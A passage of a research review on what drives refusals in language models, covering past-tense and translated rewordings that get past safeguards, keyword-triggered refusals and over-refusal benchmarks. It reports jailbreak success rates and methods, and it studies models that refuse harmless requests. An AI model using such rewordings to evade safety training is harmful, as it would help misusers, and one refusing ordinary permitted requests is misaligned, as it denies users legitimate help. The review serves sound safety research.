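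Golchin and Wetter infer all of this from how the finished models behave. They did not examine any company's internal test prompts or refusal-training data, and they say only that the overreliance is likely.

The inference is more persuasive for training than for testing. The models avoided a harmful answer to only about one in eight of the AdvBench rewrites, and would presumably have done better if developers had trained them on many disguised requests paired with refusals. So the training probably included few requests of this kind, or the models failed to generalise from them. But the training could still have included many calmly worded requests set in the real world, in which case it lacked fictional requests rather than requests without alarming words. Developers may also have deliberately taught their models to help with fiction, to reduce over-refusal. They would then have intended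 some of the answers that Golchin and Wetter count as failures.

Agreement between internal tests and public benchmarks is weaker evidence, because two tests can lead to the same verdict without sharing a flaw. A company could find that many disguised requests succeed against its model and release it anyway, relying on filters and monitoring to catch the worst cases. To outsiders, it would look the same as a company that never found the problem in its tests. "Reasonably safe" is also Golchin and Wetter's own summary of long reports by several companies, which may not have measured the same thing. Developers' published results for particular tests are more informative than such an overall verdict.

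Golchin concludes that real-world misuse is much easier than safety scores suggest. This follows for people who can disguise a request and turn the answer back into something usable, but the experiment did not measure how many misusers can do both.

Researchers could test the claim about training without any company's confidential information. They could train one copy of an openly available model on a public set of refusal examples, and another copy on versions of those examples with the cues softened and the setting unchanged. If the second copy refused far more of the softened requests at test time, the wording of the training examples would be at least part of the cause. If the two copies behaved alike, the cause would have to be something else.

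## The view that refusal training fails to carry over to new tenses and languages

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the drop in refusals to phrasing that the refusal training didn't cover, whether or not it contains alarming words. If this explanation is right, models may well answer a reworded request that keeps the triggering cues, whereas under the keyword view they should still refuse it.

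A change of tense is a good test because it can leave almost all the words the same. "How did people sneak into cinemas without paying in the 1990s?" has the same cues as the original instruction. Translation is a harder case. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that refusal training does carry over to other languages, but other researchers have found large gaps between languages.

### The past-tense experiment

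In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench into a question about the past. They sent the questions to eight ordinary models and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before they answer. They tried each request up to 20 times, with a new rewording each time. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) according to their main judge, GPT-4.

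| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts | Future tense, up to 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
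| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

GPT-4o's 1% ASR for direct requests is more fairly compared with its 57% on the first past-tense attempt. Two other judges gave different percentages, but the past tense raised the ASR for every model with every judge. Llama-3 8B did best, but it ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) that encourages refusal, while the other models ran with their defaults.

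A model that refused whenever a request contained an alarming word would not behave like this. The sample rewordings that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave GPT-3.5 Turbo as a guide keep the blunt vocabulary of the original requests. The researchers don't report how many of the generated questions also kept it, so softer wording may explain some of the successes but is unlikely to explain most of them.

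A comparison with an older attack also supports their view. They tried strings of characters that an automated method had optimised to break the safeguards of another model, Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B, one of the other judges, assessing the answers, these strings worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o. Putting the requests in the past tense worked on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. So GPT-4o resisted the older attack almost completely but was more vulnerable than its predecessor to simple past-tense questions. Similarly, R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist this type of automated attack, but it still gave harmful answers to nearly all the past-tense requests.

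The results by category fit the keyword view better. Putting requests in the past tense worked on almost every request about hacking, fraud and economic harm for most of the models, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more salient words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. If so, both familiar phrasing and alarming words matter, and a model is most likely to answer a request that has neither.

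Rewording a request for a harassing message as a question about how people used to write such messages also changes the task from writing a message to giving information. The judge compares the answer with the original request, so a general description of harassment would count as a failed attack even if the model didn't refuse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the method struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and worked well when the request called for generic knowledge. The low ASR for harassment may therefore be partly due to rewordings that no longer asked for the same thing.

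### What the tense itself contributes

Besides changing the tense, the rewording turned instructions into questions, and requests for personal help into questions about what people in general did. The experiment did not include a present-tense version, such as "How do people sneak into cinemas without paying?", which would have separated the effects of these changes from the effect of tense.

The future-tense results partly show how much the question form alone contributes, because those rewordings are also questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense reached an ASR of only 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense, so the question form alone can't explain much of the past tense's success. The figures were 59% and 74% for Gemma-2, and 94% and 98% for R2D2. With these two models, nearly any question might have worked almost as well as a past-tense one.

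Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for why models refuse harmful requests more often in the future tense than in the past tense. The refusal training examples may include more harmful requests in the future tense or about hypothetical events, which would make questions about the future more familiar. Alternatively, models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous than questions about history.

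Only the explanation based on training examples fits the view that refusal fails on unfamiliar phrasing. If models treat questions about the past as harmless, they have generalised something from their training. That generalisation isn't absurd, since few people who ask about a decades-old crime are planning a similar one.

The o1 models give some support to the idea that models treat questions about the past as harmless. According to summaries of their reasoning, they often recognized that a past-tense request might be harmful but answered it because it referred to history. The reasoning did not lower the ASR much, at 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, but it may have made the answers less useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many answers too generic to help a misuser much, such as advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself.

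OpenAI also ran an input filter in front of the o1 models. It blocked an average of 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The very low attack success rate for direct requests to these models is therefore partly due to the filter, which, like the models, was much less effective against past-tense requests.

### Training on the missing examples

If models answer harmful past-tense requests because their refusal training lacked such requests, adding some should fix the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 394 past-tense versions of 50 randomly chosen JailbreakBench requests, paired each with a one-sentence refusal, and trained the model further on these pairs. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then tested it on the other 50 requests.

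The number of refusal examples stayed the same while the number of ordinary conversations varied. When refusals made up 5% of the mix, which implies about 7,500 ordinary conversations, the attack success rate with 20 attempts fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal, measured on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, or about 19,300 ordinary conversations, the attack success rate was 24% and over-refusal was 6%. At 30%, the model refused 61% of the harmless requests.

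The remedy worked on requests that were not in the training data, so a few hundred examples were enough to teach the model something about past-tense requests in general. This makes missing examples a plausible cause of the original failure but doesn't prove it. The same training would probably also have worked on a model that recognised the harm but considered questions about history legitimate, because 394 examples of refusing such questions would presumably have changed that.

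The model may also have learned a new shallow rule, such as refusing any question about past wrongdoing. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal are not specifically about the past. A better test would include innocent historical questions, such as how cinemas in the 1990s caught people who sneaked in. If the model refused those too, the 6% and 22% would understate how often it wrongly refuses historians and novelists.

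The GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the 2% mix still did better than Llama-3 8B on both measures. Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the harmless requests and had a past-tense ASR of 27%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the balance. The 0% ASR is not very precise, because with only 50 test requests, a model with a true ASR of 6% would show no successes about one time in 20.

The experiment did not test the retrained model on euphemisms, fiction or translations, so it does not show whether the benefit extends beyond the past tense, which matters more for benchmarks. If each kind of rewording needs its own training examples, a developer can always get a good score on the kinds that researchers have already published, but the score will be weak evidence of how the model handles the others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention detectors that check the answer instead of the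 request as one way around this, since harmful answers look much the same however the request is worded.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tried to avoid the problem in a different way. They trained four open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 251,334 human judgements about everyday conduct. In one condition they used direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers. In the other they adjusted the model's internal representations rather than its answers, so that actions people judge alike would have similar representations.

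The standard method taught the models to state the right moral judgements but made them easier to attack. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 26.17% to 37.58%. Adjusting the representations lowered it to 14.72%, and the other three models moved in the same directions. This is some evidence that training on answers can teach a model what to say in familiar cases without making it safer in unfamiliar ones. But the training used moral judgements rather than refusals, so the result doesn't show that refusal training has the same defect. The adjusted Qwen3 models also refused more harmless requests. In a control, randomly shuffled judgements still produced about a fifth of the improvement for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that some of the benefit had nothing to do with morality.

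### Retests on newer models

The models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested are now at least two years old. Li and colleagues tested past-tense rewording on four models from 2025, and before any extra training it succeeded roughly 14% to 24% of the time. That is well below its 57% success rate on a first attempt against GPT-4o, although differences in judging and in the number of attempts could account for some of the gap.

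Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found a much larger effect. They wrote 60 requests about misconduct in West Africa, including fraud, making firearms, cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters. Each request had four versions in both English and Hausa: present tense, past tense, future tense, and a mixture of past and future. They sent each version once to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 and collected 1,440 answers.

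Across both languages, 60.0% of the answers to present-tense requests were unsafe, compared with 84.4% for the past tense and 42.8% for the future. In English, the past tense raised the unsafe share from 38% to 83% for GPT-5.1, from 73% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 60% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each of these English percentages is based on only 60 answers, but GPT-5.1's 45-point increase is too large to be due to chance.

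The high success rate of direct requests makes this study hard to compare with the earlier one. In 2024, direct requests almost never succeeded against the leading models. In this study more than half did, probably because many of the requests are less serious or less familiar than those in JailbreakBench. A teacher might ask how students used to cheat in exams, and not everybody would count an answer as a failure. The study shows that tense still strongly affects what these models will answer, but not that they would answer 84% of past-tense requests about more dangerous subjects.

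The results for the future tense also differed. It raised the ASR for every model in the 2024 study but lowered the share of unsafe answers in Said and Sani's. The different baselines may explain this, because an ASR that starts near zero can hardly fall. In both studies, models answered questions about the past more readily than questions about the future.

Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270 answers, and most of its errors were rating unsafe answers as safe. It was also lenient toward Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family, rating 26% of its answers in a smaller sample as safe, while GPT-4o rated only 18% as safe. These errors would mostly make the models look safer than they are, so they don't undermine the main finding.

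### Translation from 2023 to 2026

Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies, by Dang and colleagues and by Li, Yong and Bach, as evidence that preference training in English generalises to other languages. They suggest that a model maps the same concept in different languages to similar internal representations, whereas the past and present tenses need distinct ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English would then teach it to refuse them in French, but not when they are reworded in the past tense.

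The earliest results on translation are quite different. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, got them past GPT-4's safeguards. Said and Sani give the success rate as 79%. Deng and colleagues (2024) built a multilingual prompt set, MultiJail, and also found that harmful answers were more likely in such languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, starts from these two studies.

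Yong and Bach worked on both the 2023 study and one of the 2024 studies that Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite, so the two findings are presumably compatible. The 2024 study was about making models produce less toxic text, which is different from refusing a request. Training may also carry over well to languages that are common in a model's training data and badly to the rest.

Recent research on models' internal activity supports the idea of shared representations, at least for some languages. Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English safety prompts into 13 other languages and looked for a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing. Suppressing the pattern they found in English also stopped the model from refusing in almost all of the other languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that few of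 these languages were low-resource and that Yoruba, which was, behaved unusually. Yoruba alone can't show whether other low-resource languages would behave the same way.

A model can have the same refusal mechanism across languages and still use it less often in some of them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used the same translated prompts and found that models refused harmful requests less often in low-resource languages. The models still answered the harmless requests, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

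In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran the older MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the best-known models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages had shrunk to within about one percentage point. However, MultiJail has been public for years, and developers may have trained on it or on prompts like it.

Lee and colleagues, at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, built their own benchmark to compare English and Korean. It has 1,235 requests about national security and public safety, most of which use jailbreak tactics such as role-play, and native speakers translated them by hand. The answers were less harmful in Korean than in English. But when the researchers removed the tactics and asked directly, the gap shrank for closed models (those available only through their developers' services), and open models became more harmful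 in Korean than in English. They conclude that Korean looked safer partly because jailbreak tactics work better in the language they were written for. A translated jailbreak can fail because the translation weakened it, even if the safeguards are no stronger.

Other current results fall between these and the 2023 findings. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The three models Said and Sani tested showed practically no gap, giving safe answers to about 36% of the English requests and 34% of the Hausa ones.

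Individual models differed widely from that average. GPT-5.1 answered 62% of the present-tense requests safely in English but only 30% in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 40% to 48%, although a difference of five answers out of 60 could easily be chance. The exact size of GPT-5.1's drop is also uncertain, because its reported rates imply that at least 35 prompts across the four tenses went from a safe answer in English to an unsafe one in Hausa, but the paper reports only 18.

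Much larger gaps appear when models can use tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the task. They translated the requests into two languages with plenty of text online, Chinese and Hindi, and four with much less: Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help. The harmful share in the table counts only requests for which the model fetched the page.

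| Models | Page fetched: English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages | Harmful answers: English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open models | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two medium open models | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

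The four closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, both fetched a page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of requests in English and between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check for preserved meaning, the models still fetched the page 23.3 percentage points more often than in English, compared with 27.5 points for the full set. The closed models fetched about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so the models weren't simply more willing to fetch any page in Igbo.

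The claim that refusal training generalises across languages is roughly right for plain chat with leading models on well-known prompts. It is much less reliable for smaller models, for languages with little training text, and when a model is working from a web page.

### When failing to understand looks like safety

In the lower-resource languages, the small open models in the table often could not understand a request and write a coherent reply, and a model must do both to give a harmful answer. This can make them appear safer in those languages, where their share of harmful answers is 52.7%, compared with 64.3% in English.

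The effect is easy to see in a simplified case. Let u be the share of requests that a model can understand and answer competently, and h the share of those that it answers harmfully. If it never produces anything harmful otherwise, then

ASR = u × h

Suppose a model understands every request in English and gives harmful answers to 30% of them. In another language, it understands only 40% of the requests but gives harmful answers to 60% of those. Its attack success rate (ASR) is then 30% in English and 24% in the other language, even though its safeguards fail twice as often there on the requests it understands.

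Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension separately by asking each model to summarise in English the goal of a request. The four small models recovered 99.2% of the goals of English requests but only between 10.0% and 48.4% in the lower-resource languages, depending on the language. The larger models did better, at 60.1% to 94.7%.

They also had a language model sort samples of the non-harmful answers by type. Genuine refusals rejected the task or offered a safe alternative. Language failures declined because of difficulty with the language, or were generic, confused or incoherent. Of 200 non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers from the small models, only 40.0% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were language failures. The sorting model considered the rest at least partly harmful after all. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were genuine refusals.

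This audit tested models during tool use and, unlike an ordinary translation test, kept the request in English. The model had fetched a web page in Chinese or Hindi and had to answer in the page's language, so the audit mostly measures trouble with reading the page and writing the reply. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and the categories are debatable. A vague answer could be a failure or a deliberate way of withholding help. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% drops to 34.5%.

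The audit of translated requests, which also involved tools, is closer to what a multilingual benchmark does. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the small models' non-harmful answers in English, but between 23.3% and 60.8% in the other languages. Harmful answers fell in the lower-resource languages, but refusals stayed at around 25% of all answers while failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The medium and closed models had less trouble, and genuine refusals were their largest category in every language.

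Reporting refusal rates instead of the ASR doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A simple rule would count "I'm sorry, I can't help with questions in Igbo" as a refusal because it contains an apology, even though the same person could get the answer by asking in English. Refusals like this could explain some of Claude Opus 4.5's apparent advantage in Hausa. Said and Sani attribute that advantage to refusals caused by uncertainty about the language, but they did not sort the safe answers by type, so they can't tell how many came from caution rather than confusion.

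*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed alternative answers. The model doesn't write anything, so garbled grammar can't be mistaken for caution. The model must still understand the question, though, and its preference between two ready-made answers may not match what it would write for a user.

Another option is to score only the requests that a model has been shown to understand. Nawal and colleagues did this for the small models, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On requests that the models understood, the share of harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. On those they didn't understand, the share fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. The apparent gain in safety was limited to requests that the models failed to understand, though this link is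 only a correlation because the comprehension test and the harmful answers came from separate runs.

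## The view that refusal follows harm and keywords matter less

The past-tense results show that models can answer harmful requests even when the vocabulary has barely changed, but they don't show how much alarming words contribute when a model does refuse. On one view, refusal depends mainly on whether a request is harmful, and alarming words have a smaller effect of their own. If so, a model should usually refuse a harmful request in plain language and usually answer a harmless one that sounds bad, though alarming words will cause some mistakes.

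### Varying harm and wording separately

Most prompt sets can't test this view because their harmful requests also tend to contain alarming words. AdvBench requests are harmful and mostly sound harmful, while the everyday instructions that researchers use for comparison are harmless and sound it. A model that refuses the first group and answers the second might be reacting to the harm, the words or both. A two-by-two design adds harmful requests in mild language and harmless requests that contain alarming words.

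| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Write a guide to sneaking into a cinema without paying. | How do I see a film at the cinema without a ticket? |
| Harmless | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I bake bread? |

Killing a Python process just means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts only to alarming words would refuse both requests in the left column, and a model that reacts only to harm would refuse both in the top row. Both models would behave the same way on the top-left and bottom-right requests, the only kinds that are common in ordinary prompt sets.

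Let r(h, w) be the refusal rate, where h is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and w is 1 for alarming wording and 0 for plain wording. The average effect of each factor is then

harm: [r(1,1) − r(0,1) + r(1,0) − r(0,0)] / 2

wording: [r(1,1) − r(1,0) + r(0,1) − r(0,0)] / 2

### Results in two small models

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 120 prompts in each of four groups. Kwon first listed trigger words in eight categories, such as violence, drugs and fraud. AdvBench prompts with at least one listed word made up the harmful, alarming group, and those with none made up the harmful, plain group. The harmless, alarming prompts came from XSTest, a set that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand to look harmful without being so. The harmless, plain prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

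The model refused 100% of the harmful prompts, whether their wording was alarming or plain, 59% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and 8% of the plain harmless ones. By the formulas above, harm raised the refusal rate by an average of 66.5 percentage points, and alarming wording raised it by 25.5.

A refusal rate can't go above 100%, so alarming words couldn't raise refusal of the harmful prompts any further. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful, alarming prompts, 59% of the harmful, plain ones and 12% of the harmless, alarming ones. The coefficients from Kwon's regression, which estimates the two effects together, imply that harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming wording by about 1.7.

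The 47-point gap between the harmful, plain prompts and the harmless, alarming ones is far too large to be chance, but the 7-point effect of wording on harmful prompts could be. If this model was also tested on 120 prompts per cell, the standard error of the 7-point difference is about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −5 to 19, so the wording could have had no effect on the harmful prompts or quite a large one.

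These results also show that a refusal score can mislead. On the harmful prompts alone, Qwen looks much safer than SmolLM2. But Qwen's refusal rate on alarming prompts fell by only 41 points when the prompts were harmless, while SmolLM2's fell by 54. Some of Qwen's perfect score comes from a general tendency to refuse alarming prompts whether or not they are harmful.

The test's plain harmful prompts are different AdvBench requests, not edited versions of the alarming ones, so the two groups may differ in how serious the harm is. Kwon kept the source constant by drawing both groups from AdvBench, but a model that had learned to recognise typical AdvBench requests would refuse both for that reason.

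Kwon's list of trigger words is also narrow. Kwon gives a request about insider trading as an example of a plain harmful prompt, but Golchin and Wetter count "commit insider trading" as a triggering cue. So the 100% refusal rate for plain harmful prompts shows that Qwen refuses harmful requests even without a word from Kwon's list, but those prompts still contain many phrases that a keyword detector could use.

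The harmless half may instead overstate how much keywords matter. Only 54 of the XSTest prompts contained a word on the list, so Kwon decided before scoring to count all of XSTest's harmless prompts as alarming. These prompts differ from Alpaca's instructions in style and subject as well as vocabulary, so Kwon calls the gap between 59% and 8% an upper bound on the effect of keywords.

The evidence is also limited, since it comes from one independent researcher, Kwon, and two models that are tiny by current standards. The study includes no reworded requests, so it bears only on why models refuse the published prompts and can't explain why the ten models in Golchin and Wetter's experiment answered most of the rewrites.

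### Over-refusal as evidence about keywords

The other half of the evidence on keywords comes from tests of over-refusal, which Golchin and Wetter didn't run. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, including one asking about Harry Potter's criminal history. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) say in *OR-Bench* that it had become too easy for leading models by 2024, and they built a much larger replacement. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each into five requests that were harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 such prompts, including a subset called Hard-1K that several leading models had refused, and about 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

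Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the harmless prompts in Hard-1K. The January 2024 release refused 13% of them, but it refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

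The correlation that Cui and colleagues found could arise whether or not models react to keywords. A model that reacts more strongly to alarming words will refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. But a model could also ignore individual words, estimate imperfectly how harmful each request is, and refuse those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold would make it refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones that it has misjudged, so models with different thresholds would show the same correlation.

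Some of the refusals on Hard-1K may also be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are harmful, though they think the true figure is lower. At 1.8%, the 80,000 prompts would include about 1,450 harmful ones, which is more than the total number of prompts in Hard-1K. Harmful prompts mislabelled as safe would be especially likely to end up in Hard-1K, because they chose that subset from prompts that several models had refused.

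Current models do much better on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest for recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, counting only refusals written by the models themselves. Kwon's small Qwen model refused 59% of its sample from the same set. So leading models can evidently answer a familiar kind of harmless request even when it contains alarming words. This is strong evidence against the simplest keyword account, although developers may have trained their models on XSTest.

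The same models still refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests that look harmful. On Hard-1K, a separate safety classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals a user would see. The system could still refuse prompts because of alarming words even if the model handled those words perfectly.

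Over-refusal also persists in specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 received 12 harmless biology prompts five times each and refused 91.7% of the time. It also refused every run of the borderline prompts. A model that refuses nearly everything on a subject may be avoiding the subject rather than reacting to particular words, but the refusal rates can't distinguish the two.

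Wording can also affect refusals even when a request contains no alarming words. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which models choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first. These refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, and the older Claude Opus 5 refused none of the tasks. The order of the options has nothing to do with harm, so the filter was evidently reacting to something superficial other than a keyword.

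### How training can tie refusal to words

Refusal training may teach models to react to alarming words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this on four open models with no prior instruction or safety training. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The main conditions used the same harmful requests but paired them with different answers: a stock refusal followed by an explanation of the harm, the refusal alone, or the explanation alone.

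With both the stock refusal and the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With only the explanation, it answered 71%. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts in both conditions. On MaliciousInstruct, a second harmful set, compliance was slightly higher without the stock refusal, at 6% instead of 2%.

The results support both views in part. The training changed how often the model refused harmless requests but not how it behaved on AdvBench, so AdvBench scores are a poor measure of how much a model relies on alarming words. But the model trained on explanations still refused nearly all of AdvBench while answering most of the harmless prompts, so a model can score high on AdvBench without relying heavily on alarming words.

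Stock phrasing seems to be part of the reason models fail to answer harmless prompts. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though the new opening was not a refusal. With 15 styles of refusal, it answered 55%. A fixed opening may teach the model to begin every answer to a suspicious-looking request the same way, before it takes account of the details.

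A further experiment tied the stock refusal to particular words. Kim and Kim chose five keywords, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained one version of the model for each. In each version's training data, the stock refusal appeared only in answers to requests containing that version's keyword, about 51 of the 256. They then tested every version on 50 harmless prompts for each keyword. The table compares each keyword's version with the model trained only on explanations.

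| Keyword in the harmless prompt | Answered after training on explanations only | Answered after training that tied refusals to this keyword |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

Compliance fell for the chosen keyword every time, so training can attach refusals to a word. Only the last 6 points of the drop for "money" are specific to the keyword, because compliance with those prompts also fell to 42% in each of the four versions that targeted other words. With 50 prompts per keyword, 6 points is only three prompts, but all five keywords got their lowest score in their own version, which would be unlikely if the training had no effect.

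The experiment shows how developers could accidentally train a model to rely on keywords. It doesn't show that the companies behind the leading models did this, because they train refusal on a much larger and more varied set than the experiment's 256 examples.

### Adding and replacing single words

Changing one word in an existing prompt avoids Kwon's problem of comparing different requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters, five from the Qwen3.5 family and one each from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. Each model answered each version of a prompt ten times. A language model judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a sentence declining the request.

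The researchers first added an unrelated alarming word to 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time. Putting the word at the end of the prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. The effect was smaller when the word was in the middle, at 0 to 21 points.

The models don't seem to have mistaken the added word for a normal part of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate conversation, which word somebody had inserted by accident. On the prompts where it almost always identified the word, adding a word at the end still raised refusal by 33 points.

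However, a model may spot a stray word when asked about it and still treat it as part of the request when answering. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues added strongly offensive or sexual words to harmless prompts, and 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as part of what the user wanted. Some of the increase in refusals may therefore come from a change in what the request appears to be asking for, as when a request for a bread recipe ends in "bomb". The models also often answered the original prompts, which left plenty of room for refusals to rise, whereas most AdvBench requests leave hardly any.

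Innocuous words can affect refusal as well as alarming ones. Zhang and colleagues scanned the vocabulary for words that shifted the models' internal state away from refusal, and found ten innocuous ones that lowered refusal of harmful prompts by about 19 points on average compared with neutral words of similar length. The words they chose by hand because they sounded reassuring had no such effect. Any list of keywords that a person would think of therefore describes only part of how wording affects these models.

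Replacing a word is a better test of keywords than adding one, because the prompt still reads naturally. On harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models had refused, Zhang and colleagues replaced the most influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed refusal by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

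In some prompts the most influential part was a phrase such as "without getting caught". When Zhang and colleagues deleted these phrases, refusal of the harmless prompts fell by 4 to 50 points. But when they later had an independent model compare the prompts before and after such deletions, it judged at most 13% of the pairs to be the same request. The phrase sounds bad, but it is also evidence of what the user wants to do, so a model that bases refusals on the purpose of a request should react to it.

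### Fewer refusals without more harmful answers

Zhang and colleagues also replaced words in harmful prompts that the models had refused. The table shows how much refusals fell on OR-Bench's harmful prompts and on harmful counterparts of the XSTest prompts. A second judge measured the increase in the share of OR-Bench answers that were harmful. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Fall in refusals, OR-Bench | Fall in refusals, XSTest | Change in harmful answers, OR-Bench |
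| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.7 | 16.4 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.5 | 17.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.4 | 24.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.1 | 21.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.6 | 24.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 30.8 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 12.4 | 21.4 | +2.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4 | 25.8 | +1.2 |

Most of the refused requests were still refused without their single most influential word, as one would expect if the rest of the request mattered more. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the refusals that disappeared. They conclude that part of current safety behaviour depends on wording rather than on what is requested, which is compatible with the first interpretation.

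Among the Qwen models, the effect on OR-Bench's harmful prompts shrinks from about 20 points at 2 billion parameters to about 8 at 27 billion. It does not shrink in the XSTest column or on the harmless prompts. The harm view would be stronger if larger models relied less on individual words, but these results do not consistently show that they do. In a version of the experiment where each model had its own replacements, refusal of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by 24.6 points for the 2B model and 28.7 points for the 27B model, though the larger model had refused more of them to begin with.

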